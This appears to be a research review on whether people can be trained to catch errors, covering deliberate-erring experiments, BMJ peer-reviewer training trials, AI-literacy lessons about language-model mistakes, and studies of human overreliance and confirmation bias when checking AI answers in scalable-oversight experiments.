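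The transfer test was also unreliable, which makes real differences harder to see. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items of a test rank the same people, and researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more. Alpha was 0.31 for the transfer tasks right after training and 0.12 three weeks later, even after the researchers dropped two of the six items because hardly anyone got them right.

Students in this experiment solved reasoning problems, and the tests didn't require them to find errors in someone else's answers. But the validity problems are close to a rater's work, because students had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of what they thought of it.

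Wong lists several more encouraging experiments, in which people who studied a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions were better at transferring what they had learned than people who studied only correct ones. The subjects included mathematics, programming and the design of experiments. Van Peppen's results may therefore reflect short practice with biased reasoning more than the effect of erroneous examples in general.

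### Making errors instead of finding them

Wong ran three experiments on deliberate erring, in which learners write down something they know to be false and then correct it. Each involved 40 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore, 120 in all. Every student studied two 20-sentence scientific texts, one about cyclones and one about vaccines, using a different method but having the same amount of time for each.

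With deliberate erring, students rewrote each sentence with a plausible error, crossed the error out and wrote in the correct idea. Given "Bats are mammals that fly", a student might write that bats are birds, cross out "birds" and write "mammals". In the first two experiments, the other method was the same except that students replaced the idea with a correct equivalent, such as "warm-blooded animals with fur", instead of an error.

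The first experiment tested memory. Students recalled 11.6 of 45 ideas from the text they had studied with deliberate errors and 9.1 from the other text (d = 0.47).

The second experiment tested far transfer by asking students to apply the ideas to another subject. After reading about vaccines, for example, they had to explain how foresters prevent wildfires by burning dry bush under controlled conditions. Both use a small, controlled dose of a danger to protect against a larger one. Students answered 2.85 of 4 such questions correctly after deliberate erring and 2.23 after writing correct equivalents (d = 0.49).

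The third experiment compared making errors with finding them. For one text, students received the correct version and a version full of errors that a student in the second experiment had made up. They compared the two, crossed out and corrected each error, and then wrote a correct equivalent of their own. On average, they answered 2.03 of 4 transfer questions correctly for this text and 2.80 for the text in which they had made the errors themselves (d = 0.61). Finding the errors had no detectable benefit over writing correct equivalents alone, which had produced an average of 2.23 in the second experiment.

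To write a deliberate error, a student has to start from what is true and think of a statement that is false but believable. Wong gives the example of "Bats are mammals that swim", which would fail as a deliberate error because bats can swim. Trying to write it could show students a gap in what they know. Someone looking for an error instead starts from a statement and has to decide whether it is true.

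The students in the third experiment did not have to make that decision, because they had the correct text next to the faulty one. They could find every error by comparing the two, without knowing anything about vaccines. They also had to correct errors and write equivalents in the same time that the other method allowed for only making and correcting errors. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what people gain from finding errors in an argument without an answer key.

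Wong's test questions also named the relevant idea from the text, so students did not have to identify it themselves. They took the test soon after studying, and it measured how well they applied scientific ideas, not whether making up errors had made them better at catching errors. The Bad News game, in which players produce misinformation, comes closer to testing that, and its benefits for telling true from false were small or absent. Writing a subtly false step in a proof could work better than writing a fake tweet, since the writer has to understand what makes the step false. But Wong has so far shown a benefit from making up errors only for concepts, not for procedures such as solving equations.

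Most students did not notice that making deliberate errors had helped them. After the test in the second experiment, 34 of the 40 students rated writing correct equivalents as at least as effective as making deliberate errors. Trainers who ask participants whether an exercise worked may therefore get the wrong answer.

### Training reviewers for a medical journal

Like raters, journal reviewers read someone else's argument, usually without knowing whether it is sound, and report what is wrong with it. The largest trial of training for reviewers took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and began with 609 reviewers, or 607 according to a later report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported the main results in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*.

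The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. They randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. Before the training began, they asked all the reviewers to review the first paper. Reviewers who did this received the second paper two to three months after the training, and those who also reviewed the second received the third about six months later.

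The workshop covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomised trial. The self-taught package used the same materials, including a CD-ROM on appraisal techniques, and contained five exercises. Of the 120 people who received the package and reviewed the second paper, 86% had completed all five.

Reviewers missed most of the errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), they found an average of 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They found a smaller share of the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

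Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. Checking for it is a standard part of appraising a randomised trial, so many reviewers probably did so routinely. According to the 2008 report, errors about the context of the study are the ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. Catching them may depend more on knowing the subject, and the papers were outside the reviewers' specialities.

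Training helped at first. On the second paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found 3.14 major errors on average and those from the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one extra error, but still missed roughly two thirds of the major errors. Editors also rated their reviews higher, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

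On the third paper, the trained groups' advantage shrank to about 0.5 to 0.7 errors (averages of 3.37 and 3.18, against 2.71 for the untrained group), and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and the number of comparisons. The trained groups' averages rose slightly between the second and third papers, but the untrained group's average rose more, so the smaller gap does not show that reviewers forgot their training. Untrained reviewers may have learned from doing two earlier reviews, or the third paper may have contained errors that were easier to find without training.

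Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, and this effect lasted. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation because the papers were full of serious errors. But the trial included no sound papers, so it cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or simply more inclined to reject.

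The error counts are better evidence of skill, because reviewers had to name specific flaws. But a reviewer who makes more criticisms will identify more of the planted errors, and the published results don't include a count of unjustified criticisms.

Many reviewers also dropped out, leaving about 420 of the original 609 to complete the third review. Those who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it on average than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages probably overstate how well reviewers in general find errors. Schroter and colleagues also suspected that people who had not used the self-taught package were less likely to return the second review, which would make the package look more effective than it was.

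### Other trials with reviewers

Trials at other journals generally found no improvement, though most of them did not count the errors reviewers found. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewed 22 randomised trials in biomedical publishing. Five comparisons involved training, including the *BMJ* trial and three tests of feedback from editors. They concluded that training did not improve the quality of reviews, but they looked at overall ratings of each review and not at errors found, so their conclusion leaves out the clearest benefit in the *BMJ* trial.

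A longer programme, in which new reviewers worked with experienced ones, did no better. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* describes a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that compared 24 mentored reviewers with 22 others across 490 reviews. Both groups' ratings started at about 3.5 on a five-point scale and drifted slightly downwards. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

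Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, later looked at reviewer training again and did consider error detection. It found ten studies up to April 2022, covering only 722 reviewers, and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. With so few reviewers, much of the evidence on errors probably comes from the *BMJ* trial itself. Reminding reviewers by email to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their research.

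Training for one narrow task looks more promising. Chauvin (2019) trained early-career researchers to use a tool that checks reports of randomised trials for missing information and for changes in the main outcome. These researchers were more likely to detect inadequate reporting than the journals' usual reviewers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because only the early-career researchers had the tool and a specific list of things to check. The study also tested them on the problems the tool covers, so it provides no evidence of transfer to other errors.

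### Why so little carries over

Low effort may explain why the *BMJ* reviewers reported so few errors. They were unpaid, and they knew the papers were part of a study. Some may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors described stopping after listing three fatal flaws. The reviewer had said the paper would probably never be publishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A count of reported errors would record the other five as missed.

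Low effort is a less convincing explanation for the small effect of training, because the untrained reviewers worked under the same conditions. Low effort could still have hidden part of the effect. If most people stop after about three serious flaws, a trained reviewer who could find six will score about the same as an untrained one who could find four. In the Dutch experiment, the students' results counted towards their understanding of a compulsory course, and the time they spent practising did not predict their later scores.

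The training was also short. Schroter and colleagues thought training somewhere between a one-day workshop and a one-year postgraduate course might work better. They cited earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, although people who choose such training may differ in other ways. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers by the time they start reviewing.

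More practice might improve learning without improving transfer. In an earlier study by van Peppen's group, students did nine practice tasks instead of four. Those who studied correct examples got better at the practised types of problem, while those who solved problems did not. Neither group's practice carried over to new types.

The *BMJ* trainers taught general methods of appraisal, and the 2004 report describes no feedback on the errors that reviewers had missed in the first paper. Reviewers might have gained more from seeing each planted error with an explanation. The type of training could therefore account for the weak result, but the Dutch students practised directly on errors and still did poorly on new ones.

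A lack of subject knowledge fits more of the evidence. Even careful readers can't notice that a trial's statistics are wrong if they don't know which method is right. Bruce and colleagues found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, while training general reviewers did not improve their reviews. Only two trials tested statistical reviewers, and the comparison is between different outcomes, manuscript quality and review quality. Still, the results suggest that editors may catch more statistical errors by adding a statistician than by training general reviewers.

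Knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. The rules the Dutch students had learned for judging arguments were enough to solve one of the two types of transfer task, yet few students solved it, perhaps because they didn't recognise that the rules applied. Wong's students did transfer what they had learned, but their test questions pointed them to the relevant idea.

A trial could test whether trained raters miss unfamiliar errors because they know too little about the subject or because they don't think to use what they know. Half of the raters would get a hint, such as "check how the groups were formed", when they face an unfamiliar error. If the hint helps a lot, the raters already know enough, and a good checklist may be the easiest remedy. If it makes little difference, they need to learn more about the subject before practice in finding errors can help them much.

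## Teaching people where AI systems go wrong

A checklist is only useful if someone knows what tends to go wrong. Developers can find this out for an AI model by running it on thousands of questions with known answers. They could then just warn raters that the model makes mistakes, or teach them a pattern, such as that the model often misuses trigonometric identities. They could also have raters practise on wrong solutions, like the cosine one, and tell them after each attempt whether they were right.

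Studies of these methods usually measure overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output. They also need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of correct output that people reject.

### Warnings and short lessons

ChatGPT carries a standard warning that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three fictional patients, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They could then change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

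The trial doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, because the data are compatible with the warning doing anything from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with, so the warning had little to reduce. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly an error, and the trial measured students' willingness to take advice rather than their skill at catching mistakes.

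A stronger message can lower trust in AI without protecting people from particular falsehoods. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of inoculation, which tries to prepare people for misinformation before they meet it, by making them trust AI-generated information less. The study compared this with a simple disclaimer and with debunking, which corrects a specific claim afterwards. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), the inoculation lowered trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods on people's reasoning.

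Other attempts to encourage general scepticism had similar results. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their German research centre, TRR 318. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Blanchard and colleagues report that all three reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

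A short lesson can explain more than a warning can. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions to help them, four of which were wrong. For each puzzle, they could accept ChatGPT's answer or pick another from a list.

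In one puzzle, Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast, and he thinks the time is 12:00. His clock must therefore show 12:05, but ChatGPT's solution put it at 11:55 and so reached a wrong answer. Half of the students accepted this solution.

| | After the lesson | After the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers (hit rate) | 51% | 44% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's correct answers (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 19% |

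Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 for the students who had the lesson and 0.7 for the others. With so few students, the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson made students more discerning.

Many students who rejected a wrong answer apparently had not worked out the right one. Together, the 36 students rejected wrong answers 69 times, and they then chose the correct answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Students who spent longer judging wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer judging correct answers rejected more of them.

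Some lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching AI literacy improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But wrong advice can still mislead people who have taken a long course. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had no errors. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the training helped.

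### Lessons on when to use the AI

Teaching can also focus on particular uses of AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it riskier questions without putting them off low-risk ones, a more selective effect than general distrust. However, the trial measured what people intended to ask, not whether they noticed wrong answers.

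Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that works out what to teach from data. In an earlier study, members of the team had asked people to describe for themselves where an AI did well or badly. Only half of them got it right, and those who did performed better afterwards. The newer software therefore writes the descriptions itself, in a series of steps:

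1. The researchers record how well people do the task alone, how well the AI does it, and when people choose to use the AI's answer.
2. The software converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together. It then looks for groups of neighbouring examples in which a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would make people more accurate than their current habits do. It sets limits on a group's size and can also require that the rule suit most of its examples.
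3. A language model reads 15 examples from the group and 5 from outside it, and describes what sets the group apart. The software looks for the outside example that fits this description best and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both, and asks for a new description. In one case, the first description covered highways at night. After two more rounds, it specified that the highways were uncongested.
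4. In the lesson, a person does one example from the group with the AI's answer on screen and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the rule, see how accurate people and the AI are on the whole group, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The lessons combine teaching a pattern with some practice and feedback. Mozannar and colleagues tested them on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

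| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by about five percentage points, a statistically significant gain. It's less clear that the descriptions caused it. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4% accuracy. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but the two-point gap between the two kinds of training could also easily be due to chance.

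The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could seldom improve on the answers of a model with so much more knowledge than they had. GPT-3.5-turbo also sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer, which gave people a useful clue whether or not they had taken the lessons. The people without lessons had also received basic information about the AI, including its average accuracy.

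### Finding patterns worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible reasons why the lessons had failed for the language model. The model's errors might not have formed any patterns worth teaching, the software might have described the patterns badly, or people might have learned something that their accuracy on exam questions didn't reflect.

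To decide which patterns are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures. Let G be the group of questions that fit a pattern, W all the questions that the model gets wrong and C all those it gets right. Then

coverage = (number of questions in both G and W) ÷ (number in W)

error ratio = (number of questions in both G and W) ÷ (number in both G and C)

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones inside the pattern. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 200 of 1,000 maths questions wrong:

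| Kind of question | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 120 | 380 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Unit conversions | 30 | 50 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.0 |

Telling people to avoid the model for word problems would prevent most errors, but they would also lose 380 right answers. The advice on Roman numerals would nearly always be right, but people would rarely need it. Unit conversions fall between the two. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They note that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that a lower one may suit medicine.

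Some patterns did meet this threshold. MathCAMPS is a set of 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it requires. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills above the threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who had learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning about nearly nine tenths of its errors. On the MMLU maths questions, every subject was above the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo. The patterns therefore covered all its maths errors, but people could learn from them only that they shouldn't use the model for maths.

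Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find these known patterns without seeing the labels. Another language model rated how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and subject. Mozannar's method never scored above 3.25. A method that merges overlapping clusters of errors scored 4.5 on exam maths but only 1.7 on health.

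A score of 3 means that a description misses significant details. For abstract algebra, Mozannar's method produced the description "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would do little to help people recognise an algebra question. Giving the software the model's chain of thought too did not reliably improve the descriptions. In some cases it made them vaguer, with more about how many steps a problem needed and less about its subject.

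### Learning to predict when the model will fail

Stringham and colleagues also changed the measure of success from whether people answered exam questions correctly to whether they could predict when the model would get a question wrong. Someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it themselves, in which case their accuracy won't improve.

The researchers first tried to recruit paid online workers, but in a six-person pilot many responses were nonsensical or ignored the instructions. They instead recruited 20 participants from their own circle, made up of doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses that Mozannar's software had produced, practised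 with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average improvement was large relative to the spread of scores (d = 0.88). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. The lessons used Mozannar's own descriptions, so the poor quality of those descriptions can't be the whole reason accuracy on exam questions had not improved.

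Part of the gain may come from how the test worked. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and people got credit for recognising this. Before the lesson, people had no descriptions to compare these questions with, and they scored 0% on them. Afterwards they scored 63%. If the overall score included these questions, they would have added about 16 percentage points, which could be most or all of the average gain. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much people would have improved just from seeing the questions twice.

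Results by topic show that people did learn from the descriptions, but were sometimes misled by them. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The lesson had said that the model does well on sociology, and people apparently took moral scenarios to be similar. They predicted that the model would fail on these questions 16 times before the lesson and only 3 times afterwards. A lesson about a model's strengths can therefore make people overlook errors they would otherwise have expected.

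Blanchard and colleagues think that describing where an AI fails is more promising than giving general warnings. They cite work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions improved error detection in three areas. However, Mozannar and colleagues note that those experiments used simulated AI systems, for which the researchers could write accurate descriptions themselves.

### Practice at debugging an AI

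He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, put more emphasis on practice. They asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. People first judged each review on their own, and could change their answer after seeing the verdict of an AI with 80% accuracy. The AI also highlighted the ten words or word fragments that had influenced its verdict most.

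Everyone judged two sets of ten reviews. Between the two sets, 177 people debugged the AI on eight other reviews by correcting highlights that seemed wrong and saying whether the AI's verdict was right. They then received feedback on both. The remaining 57 judged eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

The accuracy of people who debugged the AI fell from 67% in the first set to 63% in the second. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, they switched to it 28% of the time, down from 34%. Since the AI was right more often than they were, relying on it less tended to lower their accuracy.

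The practice set may have encouraged too much doubt. He and colleagues made the AI wrong on half of the practice reviews, to foster a critical attitude, but it was wrong on only a fifth of the test reviews. Still, across all groups, people thought it was right on about 5.8 reviews out of 10 both before and after, when the true figure was 8. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the session took 51 minutes on average and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging.

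The task limits what practice could achieve. A highlighted word shows what influenced the AI, but the reader has no firm way to check whether that word is a sign of a fake review. In a worked solution, each step either follows from what came before or doesn't, so feedback can show exactly what the reader missed.

Feedback helps people with at least one similar judgement, telling AI-written texts from human ones. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found that training with feedback made people better at this and corrected specific false beliefs, such as that the more readable text is probably human. But identifying who wrote a text is a different task from judging whether its reasoning is sound.

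### Predicting a failure and finding the wrong step

A person can predict that a model will fail on a question before it answers, but finding the wrong step requires reading the answer. For example, someone who knows that a model is weak at trigonometry has good reason to distrust its solution to a cosine problem, but to find the error they need to know that cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ.

In the earlier example, a rater could rely only on the prediction about unit conversions, rejecting all 80 answers on that topic and accepting everything else without reading any of them. The rater would catch 30 of the model's 200 errors and wrongly reject 50 of its 800 correct answers. That is a hit rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%, for a d′ of 0.5. But the rater would miss the other 170 errors and would not separate the 30 wrong conversions from the 50 right ones.

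Knowing the pattern is still useful if it tells the rater where to look more carefully. The model is wrong on about 38% of the unit conversions and 18% of everything else, so an hour spent on the conversions should turn up more errors, as long as the rater can recognise them. Mozannar and Stringham taught descriptions of kinds of question, but lessons could also describe typical wrong steps, such as a missing minus sign in a trigonometric identity, which would make the two skills more alike.

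Lessons about a particular model also go out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o had different numbers of teachable patterns on the same school problems, and current models are several generations newer. If practice on planted errors teaches raters to check the reasoning itself, they could keep using that skill on newer models, because the rules of trigonometry don't change.

### The missing experiment with raters

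A direct test would train one group of raters on a mix of sound AI reasoning and AI reasoning with planted errors. A second group would spend the same time on something else, such as studying only correct solutions. Both groups would then check a new mix of sound and flawed solutions, including some with kinds of errors that the training had not covered. A limited search of recent papers found no such experiment, although one may exist.

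*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* proposes explaining to students how language models work and go wrong, then giving them a "microdose" of a model's misinformation. The paper presents this as speculation and does not test it.

Two other studies already contain the testing half of the experiment, but neither trained people to find errors beforehand. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) showed people a model's reasoning in several formats, some with inserted errors and some without, and rotated the errors among the formats. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately made some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Either design could test whether practice helps if a randomly chosen half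 of the participants had a training session first.

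## Overconfidence and deference in human checkers

Raters need to know how far to trust their own verdicts, because their confidence can determine which verdicts get a second opinion. Calibration is the match between how sure a rater is and how often they are right. Suppose a rater checks 100 solutions, is 90% sure of every verdict, and is right on 65. This rater is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If a company sends only verdicts below 80% confidence to a second rater, none of the 35 mistakes will be rechecked.

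Good calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a rater accepts every answer with 75% confidence. The rater's confidence matches their accuracy, but they never catch an error. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher when the rater is right than when they are wrong.

Overconfidence in one's own checking is a belief, while overreliance on the AI is a behavior, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Someone who is too sure of their own algebra may reject a correct solution, and so rely on the AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found this kind of underreliance among people who overestimated their own competence.

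Other people accept answers they doubt. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot and planted false information in its answers. The people who relied most on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it.

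### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge, such as a person, can supervise a stronger model. An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that a person can do this simply by talking to the model. People who talked to the model answered MMLU exam questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

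Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found little sign that cross-examining the model helped on these questions. People who reached the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. People were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

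Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The message counts don't prove this, since a hard question could lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. But Bowman's participants also answered questions about long stories that they didn't have time to read in full, so they could rarely have known the answers. On those questions, the number of messages did not predict accuracy.

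The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and defers to the model on the other 80:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on the 20 questions that the person knows | 10 | 0 |
| Model's errors on the other 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Right answers, model alone | 75 | 95 |
| Right answers, person and model together | 85 | 95 |
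| Share of the model's errors that the person catches | 40% | 0% |

With the weaker model, the pair gets ten more answers right than the model alone. This gain can be mistaken for successful oversight, but the person has not evaluated any of the model's arguments, so they add nothing once the model knows everything they know.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language.

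In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and said how sure they were, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model answered three of the four correctly (75%). People were right 55% of the time at first and 69% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Another group first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

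The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also reports how much people's confidence in the model's answer changed. The average change would take someone who began 50% sure to about 82% when the model was right and about 69% when it was wrong. People therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones. They also had some help from the model, which sometimes argued for the right answer during a conversation after first giving a wrong one.

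Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. However, their final probabilities matched the outcomes less well overall. Recchia and colleagues explain that the model was right most of the time, so people who confidently agreed with it usually scored well. A change that helps people catch errors can therefore make their calibration look worse.

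The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question. For each one, they said how sure they were, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Recchia and colleagues had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

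The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. Even after doing research, neither group was right more often than someone who accepted every answer GPT-4 gave would have been.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. In a later wave, participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

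Participants' notes suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and, when they found nothing, took that as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on the checker's hit rate, the share of errors they would find. Suppose a checker starts out 75% sure of an answer and never finds a contradiction when the answer is right. An unsuccessful search should make them 94% sure if their hit rate is 80%, but only 79% sure if it is 20%. A checker who overestimates their own hit rate will therefore trust the AI too much.

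A checker who weighed the evidence correctly would become surer of some wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers would fall. With a hit rate of 20%, confidence would drop to zero for the wrong answers they caught and rise to 79% for the rest, bringing the average down from 75% to 63%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

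The research questions may have done little to counter this bias because many of them were poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than the freelancers' scores. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two got only 50% and 58%. This group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, its results show that some people could find the answers online, and the freelancers' narrow range of scores is what we would expect if most of them mainly followed GPT-4.

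The findings on wrong answers come from only 12 questions. Recchia and colleagues also note that the bias may be weaker when experts do the checking or when the answers are easier to evaluate. Answers in worked mathematics may be easier to evaluate.

### Grades from a colleague or an AI

The freelancers may have deferred only because they couldn't tell who was right. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), tested people who had everything they needed to correct an error. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8, and the others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked what grade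 the teacher would give.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 given, 8 deserved | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5 given, 2 deserved | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too low, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap that remained when the grade was labelled as a colleague's. When the grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

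The AI label explains only a small part of why teachers didn't fully correct the suggested grades. Those grades were three points off, and teachers who thought they came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade. The rest could come from reluctance to overrule anyone's grade, or from disagreement about what a fair grade is.

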